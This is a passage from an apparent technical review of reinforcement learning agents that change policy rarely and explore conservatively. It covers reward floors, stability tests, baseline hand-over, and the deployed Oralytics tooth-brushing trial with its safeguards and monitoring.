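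The usual measures of switching cost count a move between stored policies the same as a change to a new policy, even when the agent returns to one it has used before and its operators know how it will behave. Operators would probably care more about new policies, and the exploration that comes with them, than about these returns.

*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) is a theoretical study of this middle ground, in which the environment changes only sparsely. The learner stores summaries of a limited number of past deployments, no matter how many deployments it goes through. The guarantee on its average loss has separate parts for the initial learning, the limited history and adapting to changes.

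### Counting deployments

Most of these guarantees cover small or linear problems, whereas robots and games usually call for neural networks. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) proposed judging such agents by deployment efficiency, the number of distinct data-collecting policies an agent uses while learning a task. An agent that deploys I policies for B steps each collects I × B samples. Researchers had mostly tried to reduce the number of samples. SAC, for example, changes its policy after every step, so it makes as many deployments as it collects samples. The paper puts the number of deployments at between 100,000 and a million for standard simulated robots, though its exact figures vary between passages.

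Their own method, BREMEN, does most of its learning between deployments:

1. The agent runs its current policy for 100,000 or 200,000 steps.
2. It trains several neural networks on all its data so far to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. It trains a new policy network to imitate the policy it has just run.
4. It improves this copy on imagined experience, which the prediction networks generate. Each step of improvement has a KL limit.
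5. It deploys the improved policy and starts again.

The third and fourth steps keep the new policy close to the collected data, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit errors in the predictions.

In the 2020 tests on four simulated robots, BREMEN learned successful policies from scratch in 5 to 10 deployments. With the same limit on deployments, SAC and three other methods often made hardly any progress. Without the limit, SAC needed substantially fewer samples than BREMEN and sometimes reached better final performance. BREMEN therefore suits tasks where collecting more steps is easy but deploying a new policy is hard, as with the recommender system.

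*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes learning with few policy changes as a series of offline problems in which the learner decides which policy will collect the next batch. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, reports that practitioners are also training more on each batch so they can change policy less often. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the related question of how to find the best of several fine-tuned policies with limited interaction.

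A handful of deployments is not always enough, despite BREMEN's results. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved this for linear models in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that every deployment collects the same number of episodes, N, which may be large but not exponentially so, because with exponentially many episodes a single deployment could try everything. An agent that can deploy only deterministic policies then needs at least a constant times dH deployments in the worst case, because each policy explores only about one of the dH independent directions.

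An agent that can deploy any policy, including random ones, still needs about H / log_d(NH) deployments, because it can't explore the late steps of a long task until it knows how to get through the early ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment in stages. If the first stage doesn't help, patients may drop out, and the agent learns little about the later stages. With ten features (d), a hundred steps (H) and a million episodes per deployment (N), the bounds are about 1,000 deployments for deterministic policies and 12 for random ones, leaving out constants.

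Random policies reduce the number of deployments needed because each policy contains many different behaviours. Such a policy can, for example, draw a deterministic policy at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. A returning user could then meet a different policy on every visit, even though the developers deployed only once. A low deployment count is therefore weak evidence of steady behaviour unless the deployed policies are deterministic or nearly so.

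### Frequent changes can destabilise a machine

Changing policy rarely also helps keep physical systems under control. A controller is called stabilising if it brings the system back towards its target after a disturbance. Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems* that an agent can drive the system out of control by switching rapidly between controllers, even if each one is stabilising.

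The trouble is that a stabilising controller may make some errors larger before it makes them smaller. Suppose a machine has two errors, x and y, and the agent has two controllers:

- Controller 1 halves both errors at each step but also adds 2y to x.
- Controller 2 halves both errors at each step but also adds 2x to y.

If x starts at 0 and y at 1, then under controller 1 alone x rises to 2, stays there for one more step and then falls, and both errors eventually vanish. Controller 2 alone is also stabilising. But if the agent alternates between them at every step, y reaches 4.25 after two steps and about 19 after four, and it keeps growing because each controller amplifies the error that the other has just enlarged. If the agent holds each controller for five steps, the errors shrink by more than half over every full cycle of ten steps.

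StabL, the algorithm that Lale and colleagues propose, changes its controller only when the determinant of its information matrix has doubled and the current controller has run for a minimum time. The minimum is longer for systems in which errors can grow more at first or take longer to die away. This minimum time helps only if the controllers are stabilising, because running a non-stabilising controller for longer makes matters worse. StabL therefore adds random noise to its actions early on to help it find stabilising controllers quickly.

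In simulations of a Boeing 747 in flight, the plane's largest deviation averaged 34 with StabL and 1,600 with an earlier algorithm. Lale and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to the early exploration, so these results provide little evidence about whether changing controllers rarely helps. The argument for a minimum holding time depends on the mathematics.

### A rare change can be a large one

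The global switching cost counts policy changes but doesn't measure their size, so an agent with a low cost can still change its behaviour abruptly. When the reminder app followed the doubling rule, each of its three changes had a total variation of 1, the largest possible. APEVE's successive policies may have even less in common, since the agent chooses each one to reach a different part of the environment.

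BREMEN starts each new policy from a copy of the last deployed one. In the 2020 tests, this kept the new policy closer to the deployed one than an explicit KL penalty did. But BREMEN's KL limit applies to each improvement step separately, so many small steps between deployments can still add up to a large change.

A developer can limit both the number of policy changes and the size of each, but together these limits restrict how far the policy can move. If the reminder app may change its policy four times, by at most 0.05 in total variation each time, it can raise the probability of a reminder from 0.5 to at most 0.7. Reaching 1.0 in four changes would require a limit of at least 0.125 per change.

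## Can exploration be kept from lowering performance below a known baseline?

An agent that changes its policy rarely and in small steps can still lose reward, because a small step may go in the wrong direction. Developers who already have an acceptable policy can limit the loss by setting a reward floor relative to that baseline and letting the agent explore only while its reward stays above the floor. Researchers call this conservative exploration.

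Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, illustrate the problem with Zonlex, a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any point. It could test the alternatives on a small share of its traffic for a limited time. But if the alternatives are almost equally good, finding the best one may take too long, and stopping early wastes the potential improvement. Wu and colleagues therefore let the agent keep learning under this condition, which must hold at every time t:

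total reward up to t ≥ (1 − α) × the baseline's total reward up to t

For Zonlex, α is 0.1. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious.

### Saving up for a trial

Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode, α is 0.1, and an untried policy might earn nothing. The floor rises by 9 per episode. The agent's budget is its total reward minus the floor, so each baseline episode adds 1 and a trial that earns nothing subtracts 9. The agent therefore needs nine baseline episodes before its first trial. If that trial earns nothing, the total after ten episodes is 90, exactly the floor.

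The agent doesn't know in advance what a trial will earn, so it relies on lower confidence bounds, which are values that the true averages very probably exceed. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows in each round:

1. It calculates an upper and a lower confidence bound for the average reward of each option.
2. It picks the option with the highest upper bound, as the standard bandit algorithm UCB would.
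3. It works out what its total reward would be if it took that option, counting every choice other than the baseline at its current lower bound.
4. If this total is at or above the floor, it takes the option. Otherwise it takes the baseline.

The lower bounds rise as data come in, so past trials can add to the budget later. Suppose the agent has played the baseline 90 times and the new policy ten times, counting each trial of the new policy as zero, and its budget is now zero. If the lower bound for the new policy then rises to 6 per trial, the ten trials count for 60 and the budget rises to 60. Each further trial uses 3 of the budget, so the agent can run 20 in a row. Once the lower bound reaches 9, trials of this policy no longer reduce the budget.

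A cruder method, BudgetFirst, starts by saving enough to cover everything an ordinary learner might lose over the whole run. If that loss could reach 1,000 points, the agent plays the baseline for the first 1,000 episodes. In the worst case, this multiplies the ordinary regret bound by about 1/(αμ), where μ is the baseline's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the factor is 20. Conservative UCB adds a term to the bound instead of multiplying it. Wu and colleagues proved that some added term is unavoidable, even if the floor applies only at the end of the run.

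*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to problems such as personalised advertising, where the reward is a linear function of an option's features. The researchers proved that the number of rounds in which the agent uses the baseline has a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the run, so the agent eventually stops needing the baseline. They first assumed that a company knows what its baseline earns, which is reasonable if it has used the baseline for years, and then dropped the assumption.

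If the baseline's reward is uncertain, the agent can be more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose the baseline earns between 8 and 12 depending on unknown conditions, the candidate always earns 1 less, and the performance floor is 90% of the baseline's reward. An agent that compares the candidate's lowest reward, 7, with the highest floor, 10.8, sets aside 3.8 for a trial. But those two values can't occur together. The largest possible shortfall is 0.2, when the candidate earns 7 and the floor is 7.2. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) therefore bounds the difference directly, and reports that the agent falls back on the baseline much less often.

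Two other recent papers change the kind of feedback the agent gets. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), the agent shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. Applying Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm directly to this setting can make regret grow in proportion to time, so the agent may never learn to do well. Their algorithm ignores data from baseline rounds, whereas the paper's new algorithms keep learning from the comparisons they make when they fall back on the baseline. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) covers agents that choose several items at once, possibly while rewards change arbitrarily, and ensures that the loss relative to a fixed baseline grows at most logarithmically. According to the paper, Müller and colleagues achieved a constant expected loss in 2025, but only for a baseline that takes every action some of the time.

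### When a trial has after-effects

A bad choice in a bandit problem reduces only that round's reward, but in full reinforcement learning it can also leave the agent in a state where the baseline does badly for a while. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) were the first to analyse this problem, in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

For example, a shop might earn 10 a month with its usual ordering policy and need to keep its total earnings at or above a floor that rises by 9 a month. Each normal month then saves 1. If the shop tries a different policy for one month, earns nothing and runs out of stock, the usual policy might earn only 4, 7 and 9 in the next three months before returning to 10. Earnings would fall short of the floor's monthly rise by 9 during the trial, then by 5 and 2, so the shop would need 16 months of savings beforehand. If it had saved for only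 nine months, enough to cover the trial month alone, its total earnings would drop below the floor after it returned to its usual policy.

The floor is also harder to define. A floor on the rewards the agent actually receives would be impossible to guarantee, because even the best policy can get low rewards by chance. Garcelon and colleagues therefore use expected rewards. They require the expected total for the sequence of policies the agent has used to stay above 90% (for α = 0.1) of the baseline's expected total from the same starting state. The guarantee holds with high probability. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does set a floor on received rewards, but for bandit problems with a default option that always gives the same known reward.

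The CUCRL2 algorithm also has to commit to a policy for a whole phase of learning, so it checks the budget against a pessimistic estimate for the longest possible phase. In the worst case, the number of steps on which it follows the baseline grows with the square root of the total, whereas in bandits it stays below a constant. Tasks with fixed episodes are easier because the after-effects of an action end with the episode.

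The proof for continuing tasks assumes that, under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time on average. The proof therefore doesn't cover tasks where damage can be permanent. For example, once a user deletes a health app, the agent can't rebuild its budget by returning to the baseline.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated inventory with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average and the best policy 0.603, a gain of at most 7%. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 always stayed above the floor, whereas the same algorithm without a floor often fell below it during the first 15,000 steps. CUCRL2 began by following the baseline, then alternated between the baseline and exploratory policies, and finally behaved much like the version without a floor. Each step represents a month, so one run would take more than 5,800 years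 in a real shop.

### A floor under every episode

A floor on total reward allows a long run of bad episodes if the agent has earned enough beforehand. In the earlier example, the agent can earn nothing for ten episodes in a row after 90 baseline episodes. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, argue that this floor is not enough protection when each episode matters, as when a robot might damage itself in a single walk. They require the expected reward to be at least γ in every episode, so reward from earlier episodes can't make up for a bad one.

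With γ = 9, the agent can't simply run the untried policy, however many baseline episodes came before. It can, however, choose at random at the start of the episode. If it plays the untried policy with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise, its expected reward is at least

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Li and colleagues' EpsMix algorithm explores this way, with lower confidence bounds in place of the 0 and the 10. At first, the agent tries the new policy in one of every ten episodes on average, as it did with the budget. The probability of playing the new policy rises with its lower bound, reaching one half at a bound of 8, and at 9 the agent can use the new policy every time. But the floor holds only on average over the random choice. Someone whose episode is assigned the untried policy may get nothing.

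Their other algorithm, StepMix, divides the episode instead. It considers policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and an optimistic policy afterwards, and looks for the earliest switch that it can show to be safe. Suppose that switching after six steps has a lower bound of 9.2, and switching after five has a lower bound of 8.7. The agent follows the baseline for five steps and then draws its sixth action from the optimistic policy with probability

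(9.2 − 9) / (9.2 − 8.7) = 0.4

and from the baseline otherwise. It uses the optimistic policy for all later steps. A delivery robot would thus start every trip in its usual way and depart from it near the end, and the point of departure would move earlier as the robot learned.

For both algorithms, the regret over K episodes is at most about

√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ/κ²

where H is the episode length, and S and A count the states and actions. Δ is how much better the best policy is than the baseline, and κ is the tolerated loss per episode (1 in the example). The formula omits constants, logarithms and some terms that matter less when κ is small. The part that grows with K is the same as for the best algorithms without a floor, so the floor costs a fixed amount however long the agent runs. That amount can be large, since halving the tolerated loss quadruples it.

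Li and colleagues describe their bound as near-optimal because its fixed part differs by what they call a small constant factor from a known lower limit for a weaker requirement, a floor on total reward. The factor is 1 + Δ/κ, which does not depend on K but is not always small. If the best policy earns 12, the factor is 3 at a tolerated loss of 1 and 21 at a tolerated loss of 0.1. These bounds do not establish whether a floor under every episode loses that much more reward than a floor on the total.

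In 2023 tests on a small random environment with episodes of three steps, both algorithms reached the best policy without violating the floor in any setting. An algorithm without a floor violated it in early episodes. In a second environment, an older algorithm with a floor never left the baseline, so it stayed safe but learned nothing useful. If developers have only records of the old policy's behaviour, the agent can learn a baseline from them, though the number of recorded episodes it needs quadruples when the gap between the old policy's reward and the floor halves. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proved that an agent can satisfy a constraint throughout learning while its average regret falls towards zero.

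Some newer work applies the floor to every action. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each chosen action to have at least 1 − α of the baseline's expected reward, and *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) requires the same of a network of agents that act together. In the second paper, rewards are linear and the agents may choose any action between two allowed ones. If the baseline's action is worth 10 and an untried action is worth at least 0, an action one tenth of the way from the first to the second is worth at least 9. This kind of exploration changes every action slightly instead of making an occasional large change, so it also produces the steadiest visible behaviour. It doesn't help when there are no intermediate actions, such as when the agent can only send a reminder or not send one.

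### Judging a policy without running it

To check that its performance will stay above the floor, an agent needs a lower bound on the value of a policy it may never have run. CUCRL2 and the algorithms of Li and colleagues calculate this bound from a model of the environment, which works only when there are few states. COPTIMIST, the algorithm in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023), instead estimates the value from past episodes. It uses importance sampling, which weights each episode by how likely the new policy would have been to produce it, much as Schäfer and colleagues weighted single actions.

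These weights can become extreme over a whole episode. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 100-step episode, the weight is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. COPTIMIST caps the weights and widens its confidence interval the more the new policy differs from those it has already run. This makes a very different policy hard to approve, so COPTIMIST's floor on reward indirectly favours gradual changes in behaviour. However, it chooses which policies to propose by adding the same uncertainty to their estimated values as a bonus, which favours unfamiliar ones.

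Daoudi and colleagues proved that COPTIMIST's regret grows at the same rate as it would without the floor, provided that the policies overlap enough for the weights to stay manageable. In 2023 tests, it never fell below the floor in a small grid world or in MountainCar, although the floor in MountainCar allowed a loss of half the baseline's reward. The researchers also had to cap the confidence intervals in MountainCar by hand, because the theoretical intervals made the agent so cautious that it took over 5,000 episodes to learn.

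For larger problems, they trained neural networks to estimate each policy's value and measured uncertainty by how much several estimates disagreed. A pole-balancing agent with this check stayed close to its baseline early on, when ordinary DQN fell far below the floor, and it still reached the maximum reward. On two simulated robots, a version of SAC was safe most of the time, but its safety was not guaranteed. The networks tended to overestimate the policies' values, so the researchers had to set a stricter floor than the one they wanted. Each of these tests had only three runs.

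### "Never Worse, Mostly Better"

A related aim is for the agent never to get worse than it already was. Khanna, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2023), in *Never Worse, Mostly Better*, define two kinds of stability, both in terms of performance:

- A learning algorithm is δ-internally stable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy in every episode performs at least as well as its policy in the episode before.
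- It is δ-externally stable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy in every episode performs at least as well as a given benchmark policy, such as a human operator or an older agent.

Unlike the floors above, neither definition allows a planned loss. As Khanna and colleagues point out, an agent that improves on average can still deteriorate suddenly late in training. Researchers often overlook such drops because they publish smoothed learning curves.

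EVEREST pursues internal stability by testing each new policy before it replaces the current one. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) describe an earlier version of the method in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*. It keeps the agent's target network fixed while a second network keeps learning. Every 10,000 or 50,000 steps, it runs each network's policy for ten episodes, and the second network replaces the first only if a statistical test gives at least 80% or 90% confidence, depending on the setting, that it is better. If the current policy averages 3,200 and both policies' scores vary by about 300 between episodes, a candidate that averages 3,300 fails at either threshold, because the confidence is only about 77%. A candidate needs a larger lead to pass, and an average of 3,400 is enough at either threshold, with a confidence of about 92%.

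In 2019 experiments on simulated robots, with five runs per method, the statistical test reduced sudden drops in performance for most robots. Ordinary TD3 learned faster at first, but TD3 with the test overtook it. On a pole-balancing task, ordinary TD3 reached a perfect policy and then lost it in later updates, while TD3 with the test mostly kept it. A simpler rule, which kept whichever policy had the best recorded average, avoided sharp drops about as well overall, so the benefit may come more from comparing policies before replacing one than from the statistical test.

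The tests also don't meet the definition. A run of a million steps allows up to about 100 tests. If every candidate were exactly as good as the current policy, about ten would pass by chance at 90% confidence. Slightly worse candidates would pass only a little less often, so small losses can accumulate. The learning network collects the data, so users of a deployed system would encounter policies that haven't passed any test. Even if the developers let only the tested policy serve users, they would still need somewhere to run each candidate's ten trial episodes.

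For external stability, EVEREST relies on a theorem that an agent does at least as well as either of two policies if it knows their values in every state and always follows the one with the higher value. For example, a delivery robot could follow its old policy in crowds, where that works better, and its new one on empty streets. In practice, the values are uncertain, so the agent restricts itself to actions that are very probably at least as good as the benchmark's. Khanna and colleagues tested EVEREST with partly trained agents as benchmarks. In every task, it finished at least as well as an agent that learned without a benchmark, and it did 70% better in the Atari game Enduro and 40% better on the simulated Ant. It also lost less reward while learning, but sometimes fell below the benchmark.

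Such drops in performance still occur when an agent starts with a policy trained on stored data and then continues learning live. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) calls the drop early in live learning a major challenge. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one precaution, which is to let the original policy collect live data for a while before the first update.

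### Handing over from a baseline to a learner

An agent can also treat the baseline as one of several candidates. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* describes an ensemble method called ESBAS, which chooses among learning algorithms. At the start of each episode, ESBAS picks one algorithm and follows its policy until the episode ends. All the algorithms learn from the resulting data, and ESBAS uses the episode's score to improve later choices.

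In an early test on a negotiation game, the portfolio contained one algorithm that always produced the same policy and one that learned. ESBAS performed nearly as well as the better of the two at each point in training, so it moved from the fixed policy to the learned one as the learner improved. Microsoft Research calls this a smooth transfer. The average score may well change smoothly, but each episode uses only one of the two policies, and a user may see them alternate for some time. ESBAS also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance, because the selector has to run the learner to measure how well it performs.

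SPIBB, a 2019 method that the same article describes, limits behaviour more directly. It trains a new policy on data from the baseline and lets it depart from the baseline only where there are enough data to support the change. Elsewhere the new policy copies the baseline. In a grid world with 25 states, ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced a very bad policy. SPIBB's results were among the best on average and by far the best in the worst 1% of runs. However, the new policy can't discover anything in situations where the baseline provided little data.

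*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) combines this idea with a test. The learner can leave decisions it is unsure about to the baseline, and the combined policy replaces the baseline only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement is above zero. *InvEvolve* (2026) requires replayed data to show that a new inventory policy is safe relative to a reference baseline and improves on the current policy. Its guarantee allows for differences between the replayed data and deployment, up to a known limit.

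Such tests can need more evidence than one might expect. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) accepts a new robot policy outright only if its gain is at least 1.5 times a statistical margin of error. If the old policy succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts and the new one in 40, the gain is 20 percentage points, but the rule requires 26, so the robot has to make a further comparison before the new policy can take over.

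An average can also hide a loss for some users. A customer-service agent might get better at common requests, such as refunds, but worse at rare ones, such as fraud reports. *CARE* (2026) therefore checks quality separately in each operating context when replacing an existing model with an in-house one.

### Equal reward, different behaviour

All these floors and tests concern reward, but agents that earn the same reward can behave very differently. The table shows four ways to explore for 100 episodes when the baseline earns 10 and the untried policy turns out to earn nothing. The last row assumes that the agent can choose actions between those of the two policies and that rewards are linear.

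| How the agent explores | Total reward | Switches between baseline and trial | Reward in the last ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial after every nine baseline episodes | 900 | 19 | 90 |
| 90 baseline episodes, then ten trials | 900 | 1 | 0 |
| A trial with probability 0.1 in each episode | 900 on average | About 18 on average | 90 on average |
| Every action moved a tenth of the way | 900 | 0 | 90 |

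The schedule with a single switch ends with ten failures in a row, yet it satisfies the floor on total reward at every point.

A floor on total reward also becomes weaker as the agent improves. If the agent finds a policy that earns 20 and uses it for 100 episodes, its total is 2,000 and the floor is 900. That leaves a budget of 1,100, enough for 122 consecutive episodes that earn nothing. The floor would allow this, though a sensible learner wouldn't do it. A floor under every episode avoids the problem because reward from earlier episodes can't make up for a bad one.

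Even a strict performance floor doesn't prevent changes that don't lower performance, such as the delivery robot's move to an equally fast route across town. A developer who wants the robot to keep to its usual streets has to limit how much the policy changes or include a penalty for switching in the reward.

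## How do deployed systems limit changes in behaviour?

Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, changes its policy gently and only once a week, but never stops exploring. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its main trial, which ran in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024. Each of the 79 participants received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, shortly before the participant's usual brushing time, the agent decided whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing.

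This gave the agent only 140 decisions per person to learn from, so it learned a single policy from everybody's data. In simulations built from the trial data, separate policies did slightly worse, averaging 69.4 seconds of good brushing per session compared with 69.7 for the single policy. Pooling probably also steadies the policy, because one person's unusual week is a small share of the data. But each update changes the app for every participant at once.

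*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that sends people prompts about brushing their teeth. Its reward is based on the number of seconds spent brushing, minus any seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The agent loses some of this reward if it prompts someone who has already had many prompts. The penalty is 80 if the person brushes well and has recently had prompts more than half the time. A 40-point penalty applies to anyone who has had prompts more than 80% of the time, and is added to the 80 if both conditions are met. These penalties discourage the agent from prompting people too often, even though it doesn't model the long-term effects of its prompts.

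### From a hard threshold to a smooth curve

Oralytics uses a version of Thompson sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the effect of a prompt in the participant's current circumstances, which include the time of day, recent brushing and whether the participant opened the app the day before. Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a prompt with the probability that this effect is positive. Oralytics instead converts each possible effect x, in seconds of reward, into a probability:

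ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 3e^(−0.515x))

It then averages ρ(x) over the distribution. The result always lies between 0.2 and 0.8. (Trella and colleagues list the constant in front of the exponential as 3, which makes the probability 0.35 when a prompt has no effect. They also give that probability as 0.3, which would require a constant of 5. The calculations here use 3.)

Suppose an update moves the estimated effect of a prompt from −0.2 to +0.2 seconds. The table shows how the probability of a prompt changes under this formula and under ordinary Thompson sampling with the same limits of 0.2 and 0.8. The first column is the standard deviation of the agent's distribution, which shrinks as data come in.

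| Uncertainty about the effect | Ordinary Thompson sampling | Smooth function |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.42 |
| 1 second | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.37 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.34 to 0.36 |

When the agent is very uncertain, the probability changes gradually with the estimated effect under both ordinary Thompson sampling and the smooth function. As the agent becomes more certain, ordinary Thompson sampling turns into a hard threshold at zero, and a difference of less than half a second in the estimate moves the probability from one limit to the other. Under the smooth function, the same difference moves the probability by about 0.02 in every row of the table. The probability changes a lot only when the estimate changes by several seconds. With little uncertainty, it is 0.21 for an effect of −5 seconds, 0.69 for +5 and 0.79 for +10. If an update shifts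 the whole distribution by one second without changing its spread, the probability can change by at most 0.077.

Oralytics probably never reached the last row of the table. Brushing times vary so much that, after about 10,000 usable decisions, half of them prompts, the estimated average effect of a prompt would still be uncertain by about 1.2 seconds. Estimates of its effect in particular circumstances would be less certain. The smooth function would matter more in a system with far more users.

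The gentler curve also seems to reduce brushing only slightly. In 2024, Trella and colleagues compared it with a curve ten times as steep in 12 simulated environments. With weekly updates and a shared policy, the steeper curve led to better brushing in 11 of them, but by at most 0.26 seconds, which is less than the standard error of each average. Both curves had the same limits, so this comparison doesn't show how much the limits themselves reduce brushing.

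The limits prevent the app's visible behaviour from ever settling. With 14 decisions a week, it sends between 2.8 and 11.2 prompts on average, even if the agent is certain that prompts always help or never do. When the probability of a prompt is 0.35, two consecutive decisions differ about 45% of the time. At either limit, they still differ 32% of the time. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) simulated an earlier version with limits of 0.1 and 0.9, which would reduce this figure to 18%. Tighter limits keep successive policies closer together but make individual prompts less predictable.

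The designers accept this irregularity because they need examples of both actions in similar circumstances to analyse the data afterwards. *reBandit* (2024) uses the same type of function and the same limits in MiWaves, a trial that aims to reduce cannabis use.

### Would a second trial give the same policy?

The designers chose a smooth function mainly so that repeating the trial would produce a similar policy. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that with epsilon-greedy and ordinary Thompson sampling, repeated trials can fail to produce similar policies even in very simple settings.

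The problem is easiest to see when prompts have no effect. By chance, the estimated effect will be slightly positive in half of all trials and slightly negative in the other half. A larger trial brings the estimate closer to zero but shrinks the uncertainty by the same proportion, so the agent is just as likely to favour one option over the other. With a weak prior, the probability it assigns to a positive effect is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1, however many people take part. If the probability of sending a prompt is limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, ordinary Thompson sampling would end at the lower limit in a fifth of trials and at the upper limit in another fifth. An epsilon-greedy agent would favour prompting in half of the trials and not prompting in the rest. With the smooth function, the probability of sending a prompt would end up close to 0.35 in every large trial.

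Such differences can mislead the scientists who analyse the data. Zhang and colleagues give simple cases in which a standard estimate of the treatment effect is clearly positive in one fixed share of repeated trials and clearly negative in another, even as the number of participants grows without limit. This happens when people's responses change over time or when the analysts' model of those responses is wrong. Zhang and colleagues think both are likely in health apps because human behaviour is complicated.

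Replicability concerns separate runs of the same algorithm, so it is closer to Hussing and colleagues' behavioural consistency than to gradual change within one run. The smooth function helps with both replicability and gradual change, because small differences in the estimates barely change the policy, whether they arise between trials or between weeks.

### Weekly updates and 70-day schedules

The Oralytics agent updates its policy every Sunday, so each participant experiences about ten updates. Trella and colleagues also considered daily updates, which they expected to speed up learning, but the simulated gain was small. With the smooth function and a shared policy, daily updates improved brushing in eight of the 12 environments, by at most 0.21 seconds. One likely reason is that a phone receives new decisions only when its owner opens the app, so many updates would arrive late. Weekly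 updates also simplify the statistics. Fewer updates may well have made the app steadier for participants, although none of these reasons concerns their comfort.

The agent also waited before acting on what it learned. It chose prompts with a fixed policy, based on a nine-person pilot study, until the first update after the fifteenth participant joined. The team expected this period to last about five weeks, and the agent kept updating its model in the background throughout. In simulations, ending the period after the fifth participant joined, rather than the fifteenth, changed average brushing by less than 0.2 seconds.

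Every morning, the system wrote each participant a new schedule for the next 70 days, so that a phone that lost contact with the server could keep delivering prompts. For the first day it used current information about the participant, and for the rest of the first two weeks it filled the gaps with the latest known values. After that, it scheduled each prompt with a probability of 0.5. This precaution can itself noticeably change how often prompts arrive. A participant with a prompt probability of 0.35 gets about five prompts a week, but seven after two weeks without opening the app.

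The trial used three fallback procedures when something broke:

| Problem | What the system did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Phones couldn't get the latest schedule | Kept to the previous schedule | On 4 days, for 23 or 24 participants each time |
| The server couldn't build a schedule | Chose prompts at random, with probability 0.5 | On 3 days, for 1, 1 and 5 participants |
| Data were missing or malformed | Stored the record but left it out of the update | On 8 days, for 1 participant each time |

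The first procedure preserves existing behaviour most directly, because the participant gets exactly the prompts the app had already planned. The random schedule changes the probability of a prompt by at most 0.3, because the usual policy keeps that probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

The team also set up automatic alarms, which Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. Red alarms cover problems that could harm participants or ruin the data, such as too many or too few prompts. Yellow alarms cover problems with the agent's ability to learn. Problems that matter only for later analysis are logged as green. By spring 2024, the learning algorithm had not caused any red problems.

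However, staff noticed one day that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled on their phones. The program that fetched the schedules had not waited long enough for the server to reply and had sent some participants a blank schedule. Engineers fixed it on the next business day. To a participant, the missing prompts looked the same as a change that exploration or a policy update might have caused. A developer who looks only at the policy and its random draws would miss changes like this one.

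Trella and colleagues also checked whether the agent had really learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation. In some situations, the agent's estimates in the real trial differed clearly from those in the simulations. For example, it learned that prompts help in the evening if the participant has brushed poorly, has had few prompts and didn't open the app the day before, and that they don't help in the morning if the participant brushes almost ideally, has had several prompts and did open the app. In another situation, the estimate rose steadily for weeks, but the simulations often produced the same pattern by chance, so a gradual change in an agent's behaviour may not mean it has learned something real.

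### Giving each user a consistent answer

Oralytics makes a new random choice at every decision point so that its analysts can see how the same person responds with and without a prompt. A system with many users can instead vary its behaviour between users while treating each user consistently. Microsoft's customer-support bot did this (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019, *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*).

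Microsoft's bot learned when to answer a question directly and when to ask for clarification. The company was also experimenting with letting it recommend solutions to people who clicked "Get help" on a Windows settings page. The bot's main reward was the user's reply when it asked whether the solution had helped. Its policy changed only at regular intervals, such as once a day.

Karampatziakis and colleagues found that random exploration annoyed people who expected the same question to produce the same result. Someone might, for instance, repeat a query to try another of the suggested options. The team therefore derived the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random draws, from the user's identifier and the query text.

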